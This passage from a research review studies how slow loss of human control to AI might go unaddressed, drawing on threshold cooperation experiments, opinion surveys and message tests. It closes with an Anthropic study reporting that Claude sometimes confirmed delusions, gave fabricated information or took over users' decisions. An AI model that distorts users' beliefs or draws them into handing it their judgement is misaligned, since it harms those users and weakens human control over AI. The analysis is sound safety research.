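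15/R ≥ 0.95, or R ≤ 15.8

So groups should be able to cooperate when the range is 10 chips wide but not when it is 20 chips wide.

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Members who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 with certainty; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None | 55% |
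| 135 to 165 | 30 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None with certainty; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. Widening the threshold's range from 10 chips to 20 ended cooperation, even though the average threshold was the same. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those in the comparison with gradual damage, so they seem to come from the same groups and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

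The 15.8 figure applies only to this game, because it depends on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it. If the catastrophe cost each player €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would be about 158, and even the widest range would be narrow enough for cooperation. If the expensive chips cost €2, the line would fall to about 7.7, and even the narrowest range would be too wide. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI. Someone who thinks losing control would be catastrophic and safeguards are cheap could expect cooperation despite great uncertainty about the threshold.

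Doubt about whether a threshold exists has the opposite effect. If players thought it had only a one-in-five chance of existing, the expected loss would be €3 and the dividing line would be about 3 chips. Educated people disagree about whether AI could cause a permanent loss of human influence, so many of them may have this kind of doubt.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite theory and an earlier experiment of theirs suggesting that uncertainty about how bad a catastrophe would be has no effect on cooperation, as long as people know where the threshold is. For AI, this suggests that it may be more useful to find out when an institution becomes unable to take its decisions back from AI than to refine estimates of how much harm would follow. A proposed limit on AI capability could also give people a definite line to coordinate on, but it wouldn't have the same effect as a real threshold, because a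 company that went slightly past it would suffer nothing unless somebody imposed a penalty.

Barrett and Dannenberg's own advice about climate treaties is similar. They think finding a way to enforce a target matters more than agreeing on one, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists may learn more about where a threshold is as the world gets closer to it. If so, people who fail to cooperate at first might start once the danger becomes clearer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university.

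Participants played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and could give $0, $2 or $4 per round to a common fund. If the fund ended below a threshold, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

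Nine of the ten groups that knew the threshold raised at least $120, compared with three of the ten that stayed uncertain, four of the ten that received the vague warning and seven of the ten that received the precise one. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the precise warning changed behaviour, because groups that received it gave significantly more in the second half than groups that received no warning.

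Even the groups with the precise warning were less careful than they should have been. They typically aimed for $120, the middle of the new range, which left a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A player who gave $20 would keep $20 if the group succeeded and $2 if it failed, or $11 on average. If everyone had given $22, the group would have reached $132 and each player would have kept $18 for certain. Only 20 per cent of the groups did so. Free riding doesn't fully explain this, since a player who gave $2 more would have kept slightly more on average even if no one else did the same. The players may have treated the middle of the range as the target because it was the obvious number to agree on.

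In that experiment, the warning made the threshold clearer but, on average, no closer. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a 2026 study with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested warnings that also brought bad news. Each player in a group of five had 40 tokens, worth £20, and the other rules were much the same. Groups that later got a warning began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150.

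| What the group knew about the threshold | Groups that gave at least 100 tokens | Groups that gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| It was 100 | 100% | Not needed |
| It was between 50 and 150 | 80% | Not needed |
| It was 150 | Nearly all | 64% |
| It was between 100 and 200 | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150 at first, then 135 to 165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150 at first, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

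The warnings led groups to give much more in the second half, and every group that received the more precise warning reached the original expected threshold of 100. But most groups missed the new, higher threshold. With either warning, groups were not statistically significantly more likely to reach 150 than groups that had faced the higher, uncertain threshold from the start.

Part of the reason is that they had little time left. Five players who each give the maximum of 4 tokens a round can add only 100 tokens in five rounds. In Hurlstone and colleagues' model, a cooperative group would have given about 60 tokens by halfway, and the actual contributions were consistent with that. Such a group still needed 90 of the 100 tokens its players could add. A group that had given 50 needed every player to give the maximum in every remaining round.

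Reaching the higher threshold of 150 also took three-quarters of everyone's tokens, and over a third of groups failed even when they knew the threshold from the start. So an earlier warning would probably have helped, but some groups would still have failed.

How fast people can take work back from AI would limit late contributions. If the tax office needs to retrain 400 people and can retrain only 100 a year, even a completely accurate warning two years before the point of no return comes too late. An agency's capacity to respond also shrinks as its experienced staff retire, whereas the players could give as much per round in the second half as in the first.

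A warning about AI would also have to be precise. Hurlstone and colleagues found that groups responded robustly only when a warning placed the threshold within roughly 10 per cent of its true position, and they doubt that climate scientists can be this precise unless a threshold is already very near. Even a rough equivalent of such a warning for AI would need evidence that some measure of human influence changes noticeably before control becomes impossible to recover.

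Groups can also set intermediate targets, which don't depend on a warning. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 paper describes an earlier experiment by the biologist Manfred Milinski and others in which groups had to reach one threshold by the middle of the game and another by the end. The extra deadline modestly increased their chances of reaching the final threshold. In the 2026 experiment, players' pledges after five rounds predicted what their groups gave, but their pledges at the start did not. Governments responding to new evidence about AI might therefore do better to ask for fresh commitments than to rely on old ones.

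Uncertainty was less harmful in these repeated games than in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game. Groups in the 2025 study that stayed uncertain throughout had an average 42 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with almost no chance in the single-round game. The two designs differ in several ways, but seeing what others have already given may help. That is somewhat encouraging for AI if companies and governments can observe one another's safeguards, but less so if they must rely on one another's claims.

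### Rewards that arrive later or go to somebody else

In the games so far, players who prevented the loss received their money soon afterwards. *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) changed when the reward came and who received it. Players in groups of six started with €40 each, and each group had ten rounds to raise €120. Players kept whatever they didn't contribute, and the contributions paid for a climate advertising campaign. If a group succeeded, each member earned another €45. If it failed, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing that reward.

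Some groups would receive the reward the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would mainly benefit later generations. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results:

| Reward for success | Groups that raised €120 | Average raised |
|---|---|---|
| €45 each the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
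| €45 each after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

One of the tree groups came close, raising €116, according to Edge's *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*.

The result for the trees reflects more than delay, because the trees also benefit different people and aren't money. With a cash reward, a player who gives a fair share of €20 ends up with €65 if the group succeeds, compared with €40 if nobody gives anything. With trees, the same player ends up with €20 instead of €40, so a selfish player would give nothing. People still gave nearly half of what they needed to, perhaps partly because they valued the advertising campaign. But because the trees depended on reaching a threshold, these contributions secured very little.

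The seven-week delay isolates impatience better, but with ten groups per treatment, the difference between seven successes and four could easily be chance. Impatience alone also seems too weak to explain the difference. Suppose the other five members have each given €20. If the sixth does the same, they have €20 left now and get €45 in seven weeks. If they give nothing, they have €40 now and a one-in-ten chance of the €45. They would prefer to give nothing only if they valued €45 in seven weeks at less than about €22 today, and few people are that impatient. But a little impatience can make players doubt that the others will contribute, and then it makes sense to hold back too.

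In *Cooperation, Discounting, and the Effects of Delayed Costs and Benefits* (Kölle and Lauer, 2018), players divided money between themselves and a common pot, with no minimum total the group had to reach. Delaying the benefits of the pot from one day to twelve months reduced contributions by about half, while delaying the costs instead raised them by about 70 per cent. People who were more impatient in separate choices between sooner and later payments reacted more strongly. But players also expected others to give less when the benefits came later, and were less willing to match any given contribution.

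A group can be less patient than its members are on their own. Kölle and Lauer had to raise the return from the shared pot by 92 per cent to make up for the delay in benefits. They calculate that this corresponds to a discount rate of about 50 per cent a year, compared with about 30 per cent in typical studies of individual choices. They also cite an experiment by Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi in which a two-week delay reduced cooperation from 63 to 45 per cent.

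These experiments don't show how much of the effect is present bias, because steady discounting would also reduce contributions when the benefits come later. When Kölle and Lauer delayed both costs and benefits by a year, contributions didn't change significantly. That doesn't rule out present bias, which in the beta-delta model affects costs and benefits equally if they arrive together. A better test would be to see whether people agree more readily to a payment that is itself a year away, and then try to back out when it falls due.

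In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues repeated the next-day and tree versions, but not the seven-week version, with 180 people in Australia. Nine of ten groups succeeded when the reward was cash the next day, and two of ten succeeded when it was trees. The large difference between cash and trees held up in another country, although this time not every tree group failed.

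Ten more groups played for trees, but during the game they read three short texts about leaving a legacy, the powerlessness of future people, and the sacrifices of earlier generations. Seven of these groups succeeded, which suggests that people's concern for later generations isn't fixed at a low level. But each text also urged readers to act on climate change, and the comparison groups read nothing, so some players may have done what the researchers seemed to want. *Intergenerational and intragenerational preferences in a developing country to avoid climate change* (Alvi, Salman and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser version run in Pakistan, but it adds little evidence because it had only 44 students, who chose among the rewards after playing.

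Which version best resembles AI depends on how quickly people would lose control. If it took a century, most of the benefit of restraint would go to people not yet born, as in the tree version. If it took ten years, most of the benefit would go to the people who had made the sacrifice, and the version with a seven-week delay would be closer. For an official about to leave office, either case might be more like the tree version.

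### Binding votes

In several of these games, a minority of uncooperative players can undo what the others contribute. Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game around this problem in *Cooperating with the future* (2014) and tested voting as a remedy. Five players formed a "generation" and shared a pool of 100 units, from which each could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next five players. Otherwise, every later generation got nothing. Players gained nothing financially by taking less than 20.

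When players decided individually, 68 per cent took a sustainable amount, 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that were due to continue to a second generation survived the first, and none was left by the fourth generation.

Other groups voted by having each player propose an amount, and everybody then had to take the median (middle) of the five proposals. All 20 of these pools survived in every generation. Suppose three players want to take 10 and two want to take 20. Without a vote, they take 70 in total and destroy the pool. With a vote, each takes the median of 10, so they take 50 in total and the pool refills.

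Voting also changed what people wanted to do. The share proposing 10 or less rose to 88 per cent. Many people are willing to sacrifice something if others do too, and with a binding vote they know they won't be the only ones. In a random group of five from a population in which 68 per cent cooperate, the chance that all five cooperate is 15 per cent, but the chance that at least three do is 81 per cent. If voting also raises the share who cooperate to 88 per cent, the chance of a majority rises to nearly 99 per cent.

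Voting reliably preserved the pool only when it bound every player. In another version, three players were bound by the median of their own votes and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under this partial rule, compared with 84 per cent when the vote bound all five. In the ten-firm delegation game, however, a rule still helped its members when one to three firms stayed outside it. This was because damage in that game was gradual, so each firm that held back reduced it a little, whereas partial restraint can achieve nothing when the damage depends on crossing a threshold.

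In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) asked whether voting still works when people don't know how much they can safely take. The 415 players, recruited online, knew either that the limit was 40 units or only that it lay between 30 and 50.

| | Limit known to be 40 | Limit between 30 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
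| Pools that refilled without voting | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Pools that refilled with voting | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Ambiguity about the limit made little difference, though so few pools refilled without voting that it could not have lowered the share by much. Balmford and colleagues also simulated applying the median rule to the choices of people who hadn't voted. With a known limit, this raised the share of pools that refilled only from 19 to 33 per cent, while real voting raised it to 90 per cent, so most of the benefit came from people choosing differently when they voted. With an ambiguous limit, the share was 8 per cent without voting, 56 per cent in the simulation and 78 per cent with real voting, so most of the benefit came from overruling the people who wanted to take the most.

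The true limit was always 40, so a group that took 40 units counted as a success even if it knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50. Such a group had risked crossing the limit by taking more than 30. The experiment therefore shows that voters tended not to exceed the middle of the range, but it doesn't show that they would have avoided every threshold within it.

Voting works in these games because most people care enough about later players to give something up. A selfish majority would vote to empty the pool. Having the players vote directly on the amount also helps. Balmford and colleagues point out that elected representatives can do worse, citing an experiment by Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016).

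The closest equivalent for AI would be a law that sets the same minimum of human control for every company in a market. Such a law could let a cautious majority of firms or citizens restrain the rest, and might also make reluctant firms more willing to cooperate. A voluntary code that a few large companies refuse to sign would be more like the partial vote. No electorate can bind all countries, so something else, such as a treaty with trade penalties, would have to restrain them.

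### What would be different with AI

These experiments show that people can understand a shared danger, talk about it, promise to prevent it and still fail. They make it more plausible that slow risks from AI could go unaddressed even if everyone knew about them. The success rates in the games may not apply to AI, because the real problem lacks several features of the games.

The stakes in these experiments were small. In Balmford and colleagues' game, taking a sustainable 8 units instead of 20 cost a player 60 cents. Such small stakes can make people seem more cooperative than they are, because many will give up 60 cents for a stranger but not a tenth of their income, and a company that holds back from AI may risk its survival. Small stakes can also make people seem less cooperative, because somebody who shrugs off losing €15 might work hard to avoid losing their livelihood. The prediction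 of Barrett and Dannenberg's model depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it, so it would stay the same if both were ten times larger, but it is less certain that people would behave the same way.

The players also had the same amount of money and faced the same loss. Hurlstone and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a game by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which three members of each group had to contribute the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three contributed nothing, leaving those three richer. Once the players could choose how much to contribute, the richer ones still gave much less. Letting players make pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of avoiding the loss, because the richer members could signal that they would make up the difference. With AI, a few companies and states have far more influence over the outcome than anyone else.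 That could make agreement easier, since fewer parties have to agree, or it could allow one of them to block it.

Players knew the rules exactly, including what each chip achieved and how much they would lose. They only had to trust that the experimenter was telling the truth. A government considering whether to keep human staff doesn't know how much that would reduce the risk, and its advisers may disagree about whether the risk exists. This uncertainty probably makes cooperation harder than in the games. It also means that a government could have good reason to wait and learn more. Most of the games leave this out, because nothing the players do would teach them where the threshold is.

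Perhaps the most important difference between these games and AI is that nobody in the games profits from the catastrophe. In the chip game, all ten members lose €15. With AI, some companies would profit, like the company in the delegation game that had reason to lobby against a ban.

A company that profits from delay might be able to prevent cooperation by funding research that makes the threshold look slightly less certain, without convincing people that there is no danger. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 145–155 to 140–160. Researchers could test this strategy by paying one of the ten players €20 if the catastrophe happens and letting that player send the others messages about where the threshold might be.

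## What surveys and message tests show about concern over AI

The experimenters told the players in these games exactly how much they could lose. Outside the laboratory, people have to judge for themselves whether AI threatens them. Someone who does nothing about a slow loss of control might discount it because it is far off, doubt that it will happen, or believe it will happen but care more about paying the rent. Surveys can partly separate these possibilities, but most cover AI in general or extinction rather than gradual disempowerment.

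### Widespread concern and low priority

Shortly before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the polling organisation AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 85 per cent named the economy, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI. People could name several issues, so the 35 per cent who named AI didn't necessarily put it first.

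Far more people want something done about AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, 91 per cent considered guardrails for AI important, and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. It is easy to agree with a pollster, and "guardrails" could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to a ban on the most capable systems. Still, the two polls together suggest that many Americans want rules on AI but don't choose candidates on that basis.

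People oppose AI more firmly when it takes a physical form. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 per cent opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and voters in several states backed local restrictions that November. Unlike a gradual loss of influence, a data centre has a site, a construction date and neighbours who can attend a hearing.

Many people outside the United States also worry about AI but give it low priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem, yet 57 per cent worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. In other polls, around 60 per cent say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

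Polls may count some concern about AI under other issues. For example, a person who fears being replaced by AI may tell a pollster that their main issue is the economy. In May 2026, a CBS News/YouGov poll found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Some evidence also suggests that people haven't simply got used to AI making decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey, from before and after the boom. Far fewer people in the second wave wanted AI to decide with humans stepping in only when necessary, in cases including medical diagnosis and prisoner release. But the share who wanted this arrangement for hiring rose slightly, from about 18 to 20 per cent.

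### Disbelief and discounting

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how headlines change people's views. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

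The table shows how people who read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some differences would look significant by chance. The last column corrects for this.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Difference | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | Yes |
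| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
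| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |

The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The one sizeable fall, in how people rated the impact of immediate harm, did not recur in the larger third experiment. These results cover only individual readers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction might still affect which harms get funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

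In every group, people rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm. That looks more like disbelief than discounting, because someone who discounted the future could think a catastrophe likely and still give it little weight. But discounting remains possible, because the question covered only the next ten years, and a person who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would also have given a low answer.

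The impact ratings are harder to interpret. When asked to suppose that each outcome happened, people rated existential harm about as significant as immediate harm. They may have rated immediate harm so high that the scale left little room above it, or they may not have pictured anything as final as extinction.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit either category well, because its early steps, such as lost jobs, count as immediate harms, while its end would count as existential. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the two kinds of risk aren't mutually exclusive, citing Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk. But a survey that treats them separately can't show whether people see how immediate harms might lead to existential ones.

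### What AI researchers worry about most

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). The alignment and control of AI made up 4.0 per cent, existential risk 3.4, and disempowerment (a loss of human agency or meaning through automation) 1.0.

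An open question shows what comes to mind without a list to choose from, and most AI researchers evidently don't mention extinction first. Their answers don't show how worried they are about the risks they leave out. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still answer "misinformation", because it is already happening. If every researcher did that, the figure for existential risk would be zero. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", is therefore stronger than the answers justify.

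The wording of a question can considerably change how risks rank. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when the experts chose their top three concerns, but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may reflect who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

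Worry about a slow loss of control may also be spread over several of the UCL categories. For example, the team filed the answer "Widespread delegation of important decision-making to AI algorithms with little human involvement" under a lack of human oversight. Together with disempowerment, deskilling, overuse and uncritical use, that category accounts for at most 11.5 per cent, more than three times the figure for existential risk. The true share is probably well below that, because some answers may fall into two categories and many complaints about overuse concern AI that isn't useful rather than AI that is too useful to resist.

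Of these surveys, UCL's comes closest to distinguishing a gradual loss of control from a sudden takeover, because it has a separate category for disempowerment. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks about loss of human control and the replacement of workers as separate topics, although Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing workers helps to cause the loss of control. A more direct survey would show each participant one of two futures in which people end up equally powerless, either after a week-long takeover or after twenty years of useful handovers to AI. Participants would then rate how likely that future was, how bad it would be, and how much they would give up to prevent it.

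### Barriers to acting on warnings of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want a mass movement on AI and ask why years of prominent warnings about extinction haven't produced one. They argue that parts of the public need to be mobilised to demand regulation, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. Their advocacy and affiliation are a reason to be careful with their recommendations, though their data could have favoured any theme.

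Researchers have proposed three psychological barriers to concern over AI. The first is that people avoid reminders of their own death and defend their existing worldview when they encounter one. The second is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The third is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it increases by a constant proportion.

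Suppose AI makes 1 per cent of a ministry's decisions in year 1 and 2 per cent in year 2. Someone who expects the share to grow by one percentage point a year will predict 7 per cent in year 7, but if it doubles every year, it will reach 64 per cent. In year 4 it would still be only 8 per cent, which hardly looks alarming. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research in which highly educated people made this kind of mistake even when they knew people tend to make it.

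Even a perfectly patient person with this bias could act too late. They would need a better forecast, and a commitment device would do little for them because they would commit to the wrong date. But the bias matters only if delegation compounds, as in the fast scenario Trippenbach and colleagues have in mind, where AI speeds up its own development. If delegation rose by a steady few points a year, a straight-line forecast would be about right.

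They took the three barriers from research in other fields and did not measure any of them. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these barriers affect how people respond to warnings about AI. They also cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophe from AI unlikely, so disbelief could explain the weak response just as well.

### Which messages people say would move them

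Trippenbach and colleagues measured which messages people preferred. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, seeing each message three or four times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

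Messages about jobs did best, followed by the three about children, which scored similarly to one another. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The test ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure how many people each would prompt to act. Jobs could have ranked first even if none of the 18 messages would get anyone to write to a politician. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. Much of the low score for mental health came from one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

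Participants in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about jobs, the most effective theme, might therefore lead people to retrain instead of contacting their representatives.

### Impatience, or doubt that the benefits will arrive

None of this tests whether people are impatient, but a study of pensions comes closer. In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) used a survey experiment to find out whether, and why, the timing of a policy's benefits affects support for it. Americans read that Social Security, the public pension programme, would run short of money, which would force large tax rises and benefit cuts. A proposed reform would avoid these through modest tax rises and benefit cuts now. Some participants read that the crisis would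 arrive in five years, and others that it would arrive in 40.

Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away than when it was 40 years away. Impatience could explain the difference, but so could doubt, since forecasts for 40 years ahead are less reliable and a future government has more time to spend the money on something else.

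Several findings suggest that people doubted the long-term version would deliver. Timing mattered only to people with little trust in government, and telling participants that the reform was a "simple matter of bookkeeping" made timing matter less. There was little sign that people rejected the long-term version because they cared less about the future or expected to be dead by then.

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), an early draft, gives more detail on the first 1,067 participants. Those who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money and had received no reassurance about the plan were 18 points less willing to pay, on a 100-point scale, when the crisis was 40 years away. Among more trusting people, timing made no detectable difference. Other kinds of distrust, such as thinking that officials were crooked, did not have this effect. Low salience couldn't explain the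 results, because every version stated the benefits repeatedly and kept a summary on the screen.

The evidence about trust is weaker than the evidence about timing, because the researchers assigned the dates at random but couldn't assign people's trust in government. Later research on other policies found that trust made no difference to how people weighed delayed rewards. Surveys also have trouble separating impatience from doubt because, according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, standard questions tend to mix up people's attitudes to time with their attitudes to risk.

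The experiment can't rule out present bias in the strict sense. In Laibson's formula, present bias shrinks a benefit in five years and one in 40 years by the same proportion, so moving the benefit between those dates can reveal only steady discounting or doubt about the benefit. About 59 per cent of participants in the first wave opposed the reform overall. Present bias could be one reason, since the costs always began immediately. Researchers could test this by checking whether support rises when both costs and benefits start two years later.

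If the finding about doubt carries over to AI, many people may accept that the danger is real and still refuse to pay for safeguards. Voters might agree that the tax office should keep staff who can work without AI, but suspect that a later government will dismiss them to save money. The doubt could well be greater than with pensions, because a pension reform has a measurable result, whereas nobody would know for certain whether the trained staff had prevented anything.

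Commitment devices could then help even if voters were perfectly patient, by making the promise more believable. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found Americans more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money went into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. Americans were also much more willing to pay for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee it.

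### Why a low ranking fits all four explanations

Sixty-five per cent of voters leave AI off their list of most important issues, which is consistent with any of the four explanations for inaction.

| Explanation | Why someone might rank AI low | A question that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| People do not notice | They think AI makes few important decisions. | What share of benefit claims does AI decide? (Researchers would compare the answers with official records.) |
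| People notice and put off acting | This month's bills always seem more urgent. | Would you support this rule if it began now? If it began in two years? |
| People want to act and cannot coordinate | They think their country can't do much alone. | Would you support this rule if no other country adopted it? If most did? |
| People wait on purpose | They doubt the danger or want more evidence. | What would change your mind? (Researchers would ask again once it had happened.) |

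A ranking also depends on other events. AI could fall from fifth place to eighth because a war began, without anyone becoming less worried about AI.

Nine in ten Americans call guardrails important, which strongly suggests that most people see some danger in AI. They may still have missed the danger of slowly losing influence, since someone can worry about deepfakes and data centres without wondering who decides benefit claims. Responses to Quinnipiac's question about safety standards show that most people would accept slower development, but not whether they would still accept it if China continued at full speed.

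### Whether slow erosion could mobilise people

Gradual disempowerment would happen through changes to people's jobs and relationships, the subjects that worry them most. Unlike a campaign about extinction, a campaign about gradual disempowerment could therefore begin with an everyday example, such as a call centre that has replaced its staff or a teenager who confides only in a chatbot, and then explain where many such changes might lead.

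Trippenbach and colleagues identified a group they call Tech-Positive Urbanites, who use AI eagerly but fear for their own jobs. In focus groups, members of this group described AI's spread through the economy as part of a wider loss of control. Participants more generally saw technological change as something that happens to them.

But none of the six themes in the message test was a gradual loss of control, so its appeal is unknown. It resembles job loss in some respects and inequality, which did poorly, in others. Listeners can imagine losing their jobs next year, but "Ordinary people will have a smaller share of influence over institutions" is nearly as abstract as extinction and less frightening. Campaigning against handovers that people enjoy would be harder still, since someone whose AI assistant handles their tax return has no grievance about it.

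Public anger about jobs or children could also produce laws that do not address the larger problem. A government could respond to job losses with cash payments, which would help people but, Kulveit and colleagues warn, make them more dependent on the state. It could respond to fears for children with age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise that campaigns may stall at such measures. They hope for broader ones, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, and compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

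Those broader measures would address some AI risks better than others. Safety tests and audits usually examine one system at a time, but gradual disempowerment would come from the combined effect of many systems. A campaign that began with concern about jobs would therefore do more about this risk if it also demanded a limit on that combined effect.

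## What data from deployed AI show about shifting influence

A limit on the combined effect of AI systems would work only if somebody measured that effect. AI companies hold most of the relevant records, and the published summaries describe delegation better than influence. A company that lets AI draft its contracts keeps control as long as its lawyers can reject the drafts and could write their own on short notice. If the company no longer has any lawyers, it has lost that control, but its usage data might look exactly the same.

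### Distorted beliefs and outsourced choices

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the first large study of disempowerment in real conversations, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. Their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

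The study calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about wildlife, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

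A transcript rarely shows what a user really values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, rating it none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe | Severe potential, share of conversations | Signs that it happened, share of conversations |
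|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user leaves many decisions to Claude across several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. Small percentages can still mean many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

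The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, because a person who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to mention it. But classification errors could also make the figures too high. Claude classified the conversations, and if it wrongly saw signs of harm in one harmless conversation in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. Claude's severity rating was within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of validation cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe".

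These rates are weak evidence for or against gradual disempowerment. The sample contained only consumer chats, and an initial screen removed purely technical ones, so it would miss a tax office that used Claude to settle complaints. The definition of disempowerment also excludes many kinds of dependence. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count losing the ability to navigate by the stars as disempowering if GPS takes people where they want to go. By that standard, a society could rely on AI for nearly everything and still have a rate of zero, as long as the AI continued to serve everybody's values. The rates could also overstate the risk, because most people in the study could presumably have closed the chat and asked a friend.

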